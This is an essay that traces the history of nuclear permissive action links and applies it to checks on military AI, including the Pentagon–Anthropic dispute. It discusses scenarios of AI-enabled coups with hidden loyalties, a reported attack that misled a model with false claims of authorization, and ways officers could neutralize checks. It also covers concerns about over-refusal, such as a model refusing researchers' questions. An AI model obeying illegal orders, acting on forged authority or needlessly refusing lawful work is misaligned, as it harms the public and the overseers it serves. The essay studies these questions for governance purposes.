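Kennedy's order needed further pressure to be carried out. More than nine months after he signed it, the US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) made the work a top priority. In 1974, the US defense secretary was surprised to learn how many tactical weapons had no locks.

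The Minuteman fits this explanation badly. McNamara, who spoke for the president at the Pentagon, believed he had gotten the missiles locked in the 1960s, but SAC left the locks open. When SAC finally put a working code into the panels, it was following its own staffing plan, and no presidential order is known to have prompted it. A service could therefore leave a lock unused despite an order, or adopt one without being ordered to.

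Who chose the code seems to have mattered more. In Europe, a headquarters above the crew normally held it. In France, the defense minister's staff reportedly handles the coding. On American submarines, a team from shore sets the combination. SAC chose the Minuteman code itself and instructed crews in its checklist to leave it at zero.

### Pressure from Congress

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had considerable leverage in 1960. As Holifield reminded General Lemnitzer at the committee's September 1962 hearing, certain agreements with allies had to lie before Congress for a set period so that Congress could judge each on its merits. Because the committee could hold up those agreements, it could create difficulties over warheads for allied forces. It also applied this pressure quietly. Holifield said the committee had issued no news release on the subject, so the generals could give way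 without a public defeat.

This explains the locks on allied weapons well, but not the locks on American ones. Holifield wanted the locks used "in a discriminatory way" and opposed them on weapons that stayed in American hands. The threat to block shipments was also weakening by then, because Kennedy had let shipments resume before any lock was ready.

Congress could not hold up shipments of the Minuteman, because the missiles were in American silos. In 1990 Nunn put pressure on the Navy by threatening to organize a review of its safeguards through the Senate. Members of the British Parliament could ask ministers about codes, but the ministers could decline to answer.

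### What a service gained

A lock can be useful to a commander. If troops cannot fire a weapon without a code, a government can move it out of storage early in a crisis, and scattered weapons are harder to destroy or capture. Bellovin adds that a lock stops a junior officer from firing out of desperation when the enemy is about to overrun him. General Norstad had the same worry, and his remedy was to keep the weapons away from the front, which a lock would have made less necessary.

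The Joint Chiefs did not welcome the locks in 1962, so this gain had apparently not persuaded the generals. Perhaps they already had much of what the locks were supposed to provide. About a thousand more warheads had been approved for allied forces that spring, and aircraft stayed on alert with their bombs. Commanders were getting the weapons anyway, so to them the lock was now a drawback.

The Minuteman is the best evidence that services accepted locks out of self-interest, since a working code let SAC run its missiles with fewer people. But Blair writes that SAC had wanted to cut its crews for many years, so self-interest is a better explanation for why SAC accepted the code than for why it waited until 1977.

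The submarines fit this explanation poorly, because the new safe saved the Navy no crew members. It gave a captain more assurance that an order he received was genuine. That had some value, but the Navy had done without it for decades and had not asked for it. The RAF had even less to gain from a code, since it received its bombs without one.

### The fear of a missing code

In 1962 Wiesner assured the officers that the equipment would not make the weapons less reliable. He also assured them that the president could release the codes to the field if necessary, which addressed the Joint Chiefs' greatest fear.

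Minuteman shows the difference between the fear that a lock would break and the fear of having to wait for a code from elsewhere. Even with the code wheels set to zero, crews had to turn a switch on the lock panel before the missiles would accept a launch command. SAC was therefore already living with the risk that the panel would break, but it would not accept having to wait for a code.

Evidence that the locks were reliable probably did little to persuade anyone. Wiesner cited no tests when he reassured Kennedy about reliability. The Navy's new system worked in exercises and test launches, though the decision had been made years earlier. The services would not accept badly engineered locks, but a service determined to refuse could always object over communications instead.

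Letting commanders hold the codes answers that question but weakens the lock. Arceneaux (2021), in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, sorts nuclear forces by when political leaders hand over the ability to use the weapons: in peacetime, early in a crisis, or late in one. He was writing about smaller nuclear powers, but the scheme is useful here too. Before 1977 the Minuteman belonged in the peacetime group even though it had a lock, as did Britain's bombs, whose keys were kept nearby. Wiesner's plan for Europe let the president choose when to hand over that ability.

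American submarine crews can now work out the combination only from a launch order. That rule is stricter than the one Wiesner had offered the Army and the Air Force, so early release cannot be what overcame the Navy's resistance. The Navy's objection lost most of its force once the launch order contained the code, an answer Wiesner had given about thirty years before anyone made the Navy accept it.

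### Civilian designers

The people who invented the American locks did not work for the armed services. In 1960 the Joint Committee asked two scientists, Harold Agnew of Los Alamos and John Foster, to look into possible devices, so Congress had expert advice that did not come from the Pentagon. According to Stevens, the laboratories also had an advantage because Sandia's engineers spent whole careers on weapons, while officers and Pentagon appointees usually moved on after a short time. The engineers had steady funding and expected there would always be another warhead to design, so one who lost an argument about one weapon could raise it again with the next.

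The laboratories designed the warheads, which helps to explain why the PALs are there. The services were responsible for the launch equipment for the Minuteman and the submarines, and they had much more influence over the pace and details of use controls on that equipment. Wiesner's proposal to build a lock into every future weapon took advantage of this division of responsibility.

But the laboratories could not control what happened to a weapon after delivery. Crews set the PALs on SAC's bombs to zero when loading them for alert, and about half of the American weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks in 1981. In Britain, the civilian scientist Solly Zuckerman had access to ministers, but his known quarrel over the WE.177 was about its yield.

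Having civilian experts also does not guarantee that civilian leaders will use their advice. *Principals with Agency* (Friend and Weiner, 2022) compared American decisions on special operations forces, cyber operations and nuclear policy. The military had a near monopoly on expertise in special operations. Presidents could draw on rival experts in cyber operations and nuclear policy, but still adopted what the military preferred. Friend and Weiner think the most likely reason is that opposing military advice hurts a president politically, while following it is safe. Kennedy similarly left Eisenhower's predelegation orders in place because he feared for his standing at the Pentagon.

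The president did not defer to the military on the NATO locks, so deference was a tendency that a determined president could resist. McNamara did not defer to SAC on the Minuteman locks either, but SAC later defeated his decision because he did not know how it had set them.

### A change in the outside threat

The reduced threat appears to have been important in the Navy's case, since a small loss of readiness seemed less dangerous once the Soviet Union was collapsing.

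Other cases do not follow this pattern. Kennedy ordered the NATO locks between the Berlin and Cuban crises, when war seemed closer than at almost any other time. SAC adopted working codes in 1977, more than a decade before the Cold War ended. Britain still declined to add a code after the Soviet collapse, though it carried the same missile as the Americans.

Threats can also push a service toward more control. Blair reports that in the 1990s a secret Pentagon investigation found an electronic weakness in the radio network that sends launch orders to Trident submarines in the Atlantic. Hackers could have taken over the main transmitter. The Navy changed its procedures so that crews would not immediately carry out an order that came out of the blue. The Air Force did not make the same change for Minuteman crews, because a delay might cost them their missiles in a surprise attack. (Blair does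 not say whether the discovery came before or after the decision to install the new safes.)

The two services faced a similar danger but reacted differently because submarines, unlike silos, can hide. The ability to survive an attack may be a better general explanation than the level of threat, since a force that can survive has time to check an order twice. Britain is an exception because, although its submarine can also hide, the British worry that nobody will be left to send the order.

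### Persuasion, bargain or command

*Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (Stein and Feaver, 1987) presents the lock as a technical solution to a problem that includes accidents, terrorists, allies and battlefield commanders acting on their own. Its scene of a lone American sentry beside an allied bomber places weak custody in Europe near the beginning of the locks' history. On this account, the locks spread because they solved a problem that visitors to the bases could see for themselves. This explains the start of the program well, but there was no such scene for the submarines or the silos.

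Feaver's later book, *Guarding the Guardians*, treats the locks as part of a longer contest over who controls the weapons. *The Civil-military Problematique* (Feaver 1996) describes the underlying problem, which is that a country wants armed forces strong enough to do whatever civilians ask and obedient enough to do only what civilians authorize. This is close to the always/never problem, applied to a whole military instead of a single weapon. Feaver also doubts theories that rest on officers' professionalism, which Britain relies on aboard its submarines.

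Feaver argues in *The Irony of American Civil-Military Relations* (2015) that new weapons blur the old division between civilian and military matters, and that civilian leaders decide where to draw the line and can draw it differently each time. This fits the uneven American record well, since Kennedy drew the line differently for Germany and for the Minuteman fields. Feaver adds that nearly every defense secretary since Cheney has arrived believing that the military had gained too much ground under his predecessor. This belief may have made Cheney readier to overrule the Navy.

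Blair trusted command much less. He called SAC's planners a "rogue force" that defied civilian oversight, and his evidence about the all-zero codes shows that SAC complied on paper while keeping the ability it cared about. In his 2015 account, SAC accepted a working code once it served SAC's own purposes. This looks like an odd bargain, because the civilians who wanted the lock do not seem to have known that the matter was still unsettled.

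In *Command and Control* (2013), a history of nuclear accidents, the journalist Eric Schlosser writes that all the services opposed the locks, as did General Power and General Norstad. He quotes the Joint Chiefs' argument that "no single device" could be expected to improve both safety and readiness. By his account, civilians then pushed the locks through, and officials chose the friendlier word "permissive" to appease the military.

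Parts of this explanation are too neat. Officials were already using the word "permissive" within weeks of Kennedy's taking office, and by September 1962 Lemnitzer was telling Congress that the locks had a useful purpose in some places. The records do not show whether the Joint Chiefs softened once they saw that Kennedy meant to have the locks, or had objected all along mainly to locks on weapons in American hands.

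Blair admired Schlosser's book and agreed with most of it, but he corrected one detail. Schlosser wrote that SAC's lock was on the bomber and not inside the bombs, which would mean SAC kept the laboratories' locks out of its bombs. Blair replied that the bombs also had PALs, which guarded them in storage. By his account, SAC accepted the laboratories' locks but decided when they would be locked, which is closer to what it did with the Minuteman.

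Orders from above best explain the American cases, provided that someone outside the service could also see whether the lock was shut. The arrangement with the allies was closer to a bargain. There is less evidence that arguments changed officers' minds. The best candidate for such a case is the review of the early 1990s, whose deputy chairman was a retired admiral, but its reasoning is still mostly secret.

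### What the evidence cannot show

Eight forces are too few to separate this many causes. Six possible causes, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, and eight cases can show at most eight. The cases also influenced one another. Britain shared a missile with the United States, France had heard the principles of PALs from American officials, and anyone arguing about submarines in 1990 knew that the Minuteman already had codes.

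The scholarship is also old. Arceneaux finds that the theories Peter Feaver and Scott Sagan developed soon after the Cold War are still the most direct attempts to explain how countries control their nuclear weapons. Stein and Feaver's book and *Guarding the Guardians* appeared before the Navy installed its safes and before Blair published the story of the zeros, so their explanations of American control omit two of the most informative cases.

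Stevens wrote a classified and a public version of his history, and he says the classified one includes the outcomes of some contentious events that the public one leaves out. Secrecy therefore hides parts of the disputes between engineers and officers over safeguards, which a historian of resistance would most want to read about. The Joint Chiefs' files and the report on the Navy would probably help too.

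Some of the evidence comes from recollections, which are not always reliable. About forty years later, Blair found McNamara confident about locks that had never restrained anyone. Iklé credited General LeMay with forcing through coded locks that the Air Force resisted. Blair was a witness, a scholar and a campaigner. *Bruce Blair on a Nuclear Debate* (Jacobson, 2018) reports that he also wrote a highly classified study of nuclear command for Congress and briefed some thirty members on changing the launch procedure. These roles gave him unusual knowledge and a strong interest in the outcome, but he could quote the manuals on the all-zero codes.

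Blair noticed the same problem in other people's stories. Schlosser repeats the well-known account of January 1995, in which a Norwegian research rocket set off a Russian alarm and President Yeltsin prepared to retaliate. Blair pointed out that Yeltsin was the main source for it. Blair's own version also rests on one man's memory, that of a Russian general who had been on duty and told him that the alarm was over before anyone reached Yeltsin, and that Yeltsin later staged the scene to look tough.

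Nobody can measure what the locks prevented, because no unauthorized nuclear detonation has ever happened. American submarines operated without codes for the thirty-five years between Kennedy's NATO order and October 1997, and no crew launched a missile on its own. But even an 8 percent yearly chance of such a launch would have left about a 5 percent chance of none in thirty-five years (0.92³⁵ ≈ 0.05), so the record can rule out only risks larger than anyone seriously proposed.

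The clean record is also poor evidence of how much a lock helps. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lock cuts the yearly risk from 10 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000. Over thirty-five years, the chance of a clean record would be 99.65 percent without the lock and 99.97 percent with it. An officer who thought the locks pointless and an engineer who thought them essential would therefore both have expected a clean record.

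## What military AI that defers to lawful command would check

A coded lock opens for anyone with the right code, so officers have always had to judge whether an order is genuine and lawful. Armed forces are giving more work to AI systems, and if machines eventually replace the people who carry out orders, there may be nobody left to refuse a bad one. Some researchers therefore want military AI to defer to lawful command, acting only on orders that are properly authorized and lawful.

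### Coups without soldiers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that even a dictator needs soldiers to fight for him and officials to run his government, and any of them can refuse. Military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A leader whose machines obeyed only him would not need to persuade soldiers or officials to cooperate.

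A coup leader would not need to automate the whole army. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Small groups have succeeded when the rest of the army stood aside, out of confusion, fear of bloodshed or sympathy. A small force of obedient machines might likewise intimidate the remaining human soldiers into standing aside.

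In one of the report's scenarios, tension with a rival power is rising and a military buys robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first. Later he gives an illegal order, and some of the robots carry it out. This could happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the military bought the robots.

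Checking orders would not stop every kind of AI-enabled coup. A developer might give a system a hidden loyalty to someone outside the chain of command, and the system could pass every test of lawfulness until that person called on it. Davidson and colleagues suggest audits for such loyalties, several independent suppliers, and an off-switch that does not depend on the AI working properly.

They would also limit how many machines one person can command. Orders could pass through ordinary officers who each control a small group of machines, or could require approval from several senior people, perhaps with a court able to veto them. People could then still refuse an order even if the machines' own checks failed.

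The argument depends on robots that can fully replace soldiers, which no army has yet. Davidson and colleagues expect military competition to push governments to deploy them quickly, though they accept that armed forces are naturally cautious about automation.

### The proposal for law-following AI

In *Law-Following AI*, the legal scholars O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents should be loyal to the people they work for but refuse to break the law for them. They define agents as systems that can do computer-based work as well as human experts. They want the law to require this design in high-stakes settings such as government. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen" and argue that a government staffed by henchmen would be much more prone to tyranny.

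The agents would have to comply with a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Earlier scholars mostly assumed that engineers would need to translate each rule into code. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language with some reliability. A future agent could look up the relevant statute, track changes in the law and consult a lawyer in hard cases.

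The usual alternative is to hold people liable for the harm their AI systems do. O'Keefe and colleagues support this too, but they consider liability weak in government, where legal immunity often protects officials and the state. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) say that governments should verify that agents will obey the law, even when told to break it, before giving them any power.

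Davidson and colleagues, who also want AI to follow the law, concede many of the difficulties that critics have raised. In a constitutional crisis, authorities may disagree about what is legal. If the AI tries to follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, that person gains too much power, because nobody else can see those intentions. Davidson and colleagues also consider training the AI to predict how an appointed committee would rule. Courts already make such rulings on questions of law, but a leader who controlled the courts could change the rulings the AI predicts.

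Some steps toward a coup may be legal, so a strictly law-following AI would help with them unless a separate rule forbade it. A leader with powerful AI advisers could have them search for a legal argument that the military's AI would accept, perhaps a loophole that no human officer would take seriously.

No one can yet guarantee that a model will keep behaving as it was trained to. Davidson and colleagues say that making AI models resist determined manipulation is still fundamentally difficult, and that armed forces should not deploy such systems until they are far more robust. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) also considers the proposal's technical feasibility separately from its legal basis. A legislature could settle the legal questions while AI systems remained too unreliable to use.

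An older objection is that few laws are worth building into an AI, because a well-designed system would already respect the good ones. In the discussion of *Law-Following AI 1*, an early online post about the idea, the author replied that he had proposed only that AI follow a defined set of laws, not every law. He added that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously followed the law than among agents that ignored it.

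More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in August 2025. The organizers' report, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), does not claim that the participants reached a consensus.

### Two separate checks

An AI that defers to lawful command has to authenticate the sender of an order, as missile crews do, and check that the order itself is lawful, whoever gives it.

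An order can pass an authentication check but fail a legality check, or the reverse. If a president orders troops to shut down the legislature, the order is authentic, and only a legality check could stop it. If a hacker orders a supply convoy to the wrong town, the same order might be lawful coming from the right officer, so only an authentication check would catch it.

The authentication check relies mostly on records, such as cryptographic keys and lists of who holds which post, so an ordinary computer program can do much of it. The legality check requires facts about the world and judgment about how the law applies to them, and competent lawyers often disagree. People currently make that judgment. According to Davidson and colleagues, military AI systems are now built to follow instructions, and their human operators are responsible for complying with the law.

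### An order during a lost link

In an invented example, an army brigade uses an AI tool that drafts plans assigning drones and artillery to targets, then releases them to the firing units. At 2:00 a.m. the brigade loses contact with its higher headquarters. At 2:20 the deputy commander tells the tool that the commander is badly wounded, that she is now acting commander, and that she needs a plan to destroy a bridge before dawn.

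| Check | Question | What the tool has | What it cannot know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Did the deputy commander send this? | Her credentials and the keys stored at the brigade | Whether someone stole the credentials or is forcing her to act |
| Authentication | Is she the acting commander? | The succession list and a second officer's confirmation | Whether headquarters has since appointed someone else |
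| Authentication | May an acting commander order this strike? | The brigade's authority at 2:00 a.m. | Whether headquarters has since withdrawn it |
| Legality | Is the bridge a military target? | Earlier pictures of enemy vehicles crossing it | Whether the enemy is still using it |
| Legality | Would the harm to civilians be excessive? | An earlier estimate of how many people are nearby | Who is on the bridge now |
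| Legality | Has a ceasefire begun? | Orders up to 2:00 a.m. | Anything headquarters has announced since |

The tool can do most of the authentication check without the link if someone loaded the keys and the succession list in advance. The weak point is verifying the commander's injury, because the tool can rely only on statements from his deputy and a second officer. Requiring the second officer's confirmation applies the two-person rule, which fails if the two are acting together.

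The legality check is harder to complete. A bridge that carries enemy military traffic is usually a lawful target, but attacking it is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The tool's information about both the harm and the advantage is old, so it would be guessing about legality whether it refused or released the plan.

A better design would have the tool draft the plan, because a draft harms no one, and list any missing facts. It could request a new drone picture of the bridge and hold the plan until the acting commander had seen the picture and confirmed the order. If she can also reach the artillery by radio, the tool can only delay her.

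Suppose instead that she had asked for a plan to surround the national parliament. The time of the last message from headquarters would hardly matter. No ordinary brigade order could authorize this, so the tool could decline at once. A legality check is most useful for such flagrant orders, which are also the ones that worry people who fear coups. Even here, someone could deceive the tool by describing the parliament as an enemy headquarters. Davidson and colleagues warn that AI systems will usually have less information about their situation than people do, which makes them easier to fool.

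Commanders would notice the tool's mistakes in close cases. Suppose one order in 1,000 is unlawful, and the check stops 90 percent of unlawful orders and 2 percent of lawful ones. Out of 100,000 orders, it would stop 90 of the 100 unlawful ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 lawful ones. About 96 percent of the stopped orders would be lawful. Officers would learn that a refusal was almost always a mistake and would look for ways around the check.

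If the check wrongly stopped only one lawful order in 10,000, it would stop about 10 lawful orders along with the 90 unlawful ones, and officers would have good reason to take it seriously. Until a tool is that accurate, it makes more sense for it to ask a person to confirm a doubtful order, which takes minutes, than to refuse outright, since wrongly refusing a lawful order could make the mission fail.

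### Enforcing authority while a system runs

Burak Oktenli, a civilian researcher, made two proposals in 2026 for controlling what an autonomous system may do while it is running. Both appeared in articles for the US Military Academy's Modern War Institute, which notes that his views are not the Army's.

His first article describes a gap between the authority a commander holds and what a machine does before anyone can intervene. If a system acts by default while a person only watches, any action it finishes before the person can react is in practice unauthorized. Checking each action separately does not solve this, because steps that look harmless can add up to serious harm.

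False claims can also defeat safeguards inside the AI model. Oktenli cites a cyberattack on about thirty organizations that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. The attackers got the developer's model to carry out most of the attack by falsely claiming that it was taking part in an authorized defensive exercise. An authentication check should prevent a model from acting on such a false claim of authority.

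Oktenli would therefore put the authority check outside the model, ideally tied to hardware the model does not control. Before any high-stakes action, the system would pause for a fixed time and abort if authorization did not arrive. How freely the system could act would depend on the target. A drone might reposition or collect more data on its own, but a strike near protected civilian buildings would need a person's explicit approval.

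In the bridge example, a separate mechanism would control the release of the strike, so no argument could get the planning tool to release it. That works well for authentication, where the mechanism compares an order with stored records. The legality check would be harder to move outside the model, since some system or person still has to interpret the law. A system that stops whenever authorization is missing will also stop when an enemy has cut the communications link.

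Oktenli's second Modern War Institute article covers how a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles while it looks for a target, should regain permission to attack when its link comes back. If jamming makes its information unreliable, the drone should lose that permission immediately. But if it regains full permission at the first clean signal, an enemy who jams it in short bursts can influence when it is allowed to fire. Oktenli's rule is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." The drone should first need reliable information over a longer period, confirmation from an independent source, or new input from its operator.

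The permission should also depend on the evidence for it. If the brigade's link returned for ten seconds at 3:00 a.m., the planning tool should not treat the 2:20 order as approved until headquarters confirmed who was in command and that the strike was still allowed.

One objection is that an enemy could protect itself by jamming constantly. Oktenli answers that the drone could keep its other functions, such as tracking a target or returning to a safe area, and could still attack some kinds of target that several of its own sensors had confirmed. Jamming would then prevent fewer strikes, but it would still prevent some. He accepts that the right balance depends on the weapon, and that a short-range defense against a mass attack needs a different rule from a drone hunting near civilians.

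Others in the military have made related suggestions. A recent essay in *Military Review*, an Army journal, argues that commanders should build their targeting standards into autonomous weapons and withdraw a weapon's authority to attack when it becomes less reliable.

### American rules in late 2026

Current American rules place duties on the people who buy, test and command autonomous systems. As Oktenli describes them in his two articles, the rules do not require a machine to judge whether an order is lawful.

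| Rule | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department Directive 3000.09 | Weapon designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force"; realistic testing; legal review before the department buys or modifies a weapon | How to make sure that a person's judgment comes before the machine's action |
| Defense Department Manual 5000.101 | Tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems against electronic attack and deceptive inputs, including how they behave when they partly fail | How a system's permissions should change during such an attack |
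| National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 | Standard frameworks for assessing AI models, and senior officials to oversee advanced AI | What a particular system may do in the field |

Directive 3000.09 also calls for a weapon to end an attack, or get more input from its operator before continuing, if it cannot complete the attack within its limits of time, place and conditions. This is close to Oktenli's idea of stopping when authorization is missing, but it concerns the limits of an attack that someone has already approved, not whether the approval was proper.

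The legal review takes place before the department buys or changes a weapon, so it covers the weapon and not each order a commander gives. The directive applies to weapon systems, and a tool that only drafts plans, like the one in the example, may not count as one.

The United States made a similar international commitment to human judgment in the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy.

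### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, has spent much of 2026 in court with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, over which uses Anthropic could forbid in its contract. The danger of an AI that refuses also came up in the cases.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It later sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. In February 2026, Anthropic refused Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's request to remove its limits, the Romanian newspaper Adevărul reports in *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

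On 3 March Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. His department could then exclude the company's products from its contracts and tell its contractors to stop using them for defense work.

The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarizes the government's case. According to the government's evidence, Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that an operation the department might carry out would violate Anthropic's terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations.

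Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, put the complaint more bluntly on CNBC on 20 November. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said that Anthropic and its terms of service "don't want to do the things that we need them to do". He said the terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and that a supplier was a risk if weapons makers could not use its product. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two limits reported from the negotiations.

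Anthropic argues the government is punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety and that the department misused a law meant for hostile foreign suppliers. It estimates that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a more critical law-firm account, adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals the government had cited. The government also dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government's version of Claude after delivery.

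The courts have split over two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of them, calling it "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person". The appeals court therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. The dissenting judge thought the law in the Washington case also required malicious intent.

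Anthropic's limits go beyond a legality check, because they would rule out fully autonomous weapons even where such weapons are lawful. An AI that refused only unlawful orders would, in principle, suit a customer who wanted every lawful use. But it would sometimes mistake a lawful order for an unlawful one, and the appeals court accepted that it was reasonable to fear a model refusing during operations. The court did not rule on legality checks, but its reasoning could still help a future defense secretary exclude a supplier that insisted on one.

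On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek 2026). A think tank aligned with President Trump supported the Pentagon. On 18 November the government asked the court to refuse, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek 2026).

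Two days later the request was still pending. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The California judgment still blocks one designation, and the other remains in force. The Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, but Michael said on 20 November that the department no longer used Claude for "war activities".

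## How far the history of the locks applies to military AI

The Pentagon's fear that Claude might refuse to work during an operation resembles General Lemnitzer's fear in 1962 that a lock might disarm his troops. The services eventually accepted most of the locks, so what helped persuade them might also help the Pentagon accept AI that defers to lawful command. But a lock restrains officers on the president's behalf, while a legality check would have to restrain the president too.

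### Counterparts to what helped the locks

SAC began using a real code on the Minuteman when doing so let it run the missiles with fewer people. In his first article for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli describes a similar gain for commanders from controls on AI. He argues that commanders cannot confidently send an autonomous system forward if they cannot limit what it may attack, so a dependable limit would let the force use such systems where the stakes are highest.

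That argument works only if commanders would not get the systems without a check. NATO's commanders were already getting their warheads in 1962, so they saw the locks as a pure loss. Military AI now has plenty of money and political support. Breaking Defense (2026) reports a funding request of almost $55 billion for the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to remove unnecessary barriers. Officers have little reason to ask for a check if they will get the systems anyway.

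Jerome Wiesner made the locks easier to accept by letting the president send the codes to the field in a crisis. An AI check could likewise let a low-level command, such as a brigade, override it at first, and reserve that power for higher commands later. *Machines Under Command*, an article in the conservative journal The American Mind, proposes that commanders control autonomous weapons with the statuses air defense crews already use. Under "weapons hold," crews fire only in self-defense or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight," they fire only at targets they have positively identified as hostile, and under "weapons free," at anything they have not identified as friendly. "Weapons free" might suit a declared war zone in the Taiwan Strait, where warships are easy to recognize, but a weapon over a crowded city would need a person's approval for each attack.

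Officers would probably accept this readily because they would control the setting, but it would do little to restrain a commander who set it too loosely. The American Mind answers that the country already trusts commanders to direct soldiers under these rules. But soldiers can refuse an order, and the machines would not. A low-level override could work for an authentication check if someone other than the sender of the order held it. If the officer who gave a doubtful order could also override the legality check, the check would be only a warning.

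Proof that the locks were reliable did little to win officers over in the 1960s, because they worried more about a missing code than a broken switch. Such proof should matter more for AI, where the check itself is likely to make mistakes. To be 95 percent confident that a check wrongly stops fewer than one lawful order in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a mistake, because 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A laboratory could run that many, but the result would apply only to orders like those in the test, and the testers might have to repeat the trials whenever the supplier updated the model.

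Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) explain in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* why peacetime testing is a poor guide to how AI weapons will perform. AI systems often do much worse in conditions that differ from their training, even when a person would consider the difference irrelevant. A weapon that developers keep adjusting to do well in trials in temperate Europe may get worse in the tropics, even if its original training covered them. Its performance can also drift after deployment, and its operators may be unable to tell why it chose a target.

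An article in War on the Rocks, an online defense journal, proposes a numerical limit on the chance that AI in nuclear command will cause an accidental launch. The idea comes from the regulation of civil nuclear power. Warhead designers had such a limit for accidents but never found a meaningful one for deliberate misuse, which an AI check on orders would have to prevent.

Military AI has no close counterpart to the civilian laboratories that designed the warheads. Private companies build the most capable models. They influence the design, as Los Alamos and Sandia did, but they do not answer to a president or a congressional committee in the way the AEC did. Trump's memorandum tells the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to write standard methods for testing AI and to send them to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director for review. These White House officials would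 not have a laboratory of their own that could build a check into a system and defend it for thirty years. The Energy Department, which now owns the weapons laboratories, has a part in the memorandum's plans and might be able to take on that role.

Congress could still attach conditions to the $55 billion, because the Pentagon cannot spend it until Congress appropriates it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, wants Congress to write at least five safeguards into law before the Pentagon goes further. They include human involvement in any decision on lethal force, and explanations that a person can read before acting on an AI system's recommendation. The group would build on a proposal by Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic lawmaker. Conditions on the money may be more promising than a separate bill, because Congress can let a bill die by doing nothing but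 must act before the Pentagon gets new money.

### How officers could neutralize a check

Officers could disable an AI check without removing it, much as SAC did with the Minuteman code. A whole shift might work under one officer's login, so that the authentication check always passed. A unit might turn on an emergency setting during an exercise and leave it on. The person who must approve each action might press the button without reading the request.

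An article in War Room, the Army War College's online journal, describes how decision-makers under pressure can slide from honest ways of coping into dishonest ones, and applies this to AI-enabled military systems. An officer who has to approve more recommendations than he can read may start approving them all and tell himself he is still checking them.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organization Apollo Research, suggest limiting the damage by giving an AI system only the permissions it needs for its task. A planning tool with no connection to the guns cannot fire them, even if its legality check is off.

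Inspectors from outside the unit would also have to find out whether the check was working. In 1962 the Pentagon planned to send NATO's nuclear sites unannounced practice release messages. Inspectors could likewise send practice orders that were plainly unlawful and count how many the tools stopped. They could also look at the records. If officers approved strikes after an average of two seconds, their approval would restrain the system about as much as a code of eight zeros. McNamara had no such record from SAC's panels, though he would have needed to ask for one.

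### Where the comparison fails

A nuclear lock controls one rare act. Every use of the weapon has to go through the same arming circuit, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Crews use the lock mainly in maintenance and exercises, so it can be slow and awkward without causing much trouble. A check on military AI would apply to routine work. If 1,000 units each gave an AI tool 500 tasks a day, for example, a check that wrongly stopped one task in 10,000 would cause 50 false stops a day, and some commanders would complain about each of them.

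Frequent use also has an advantage, because people would soon notice the faults in a check on military AI that handled thousands of tasks, and a long period in which it stopped nothing would look suspicious. The all-zero Minuteman codes lasted for years partly because nobody ever needed to launch the missiles in war.

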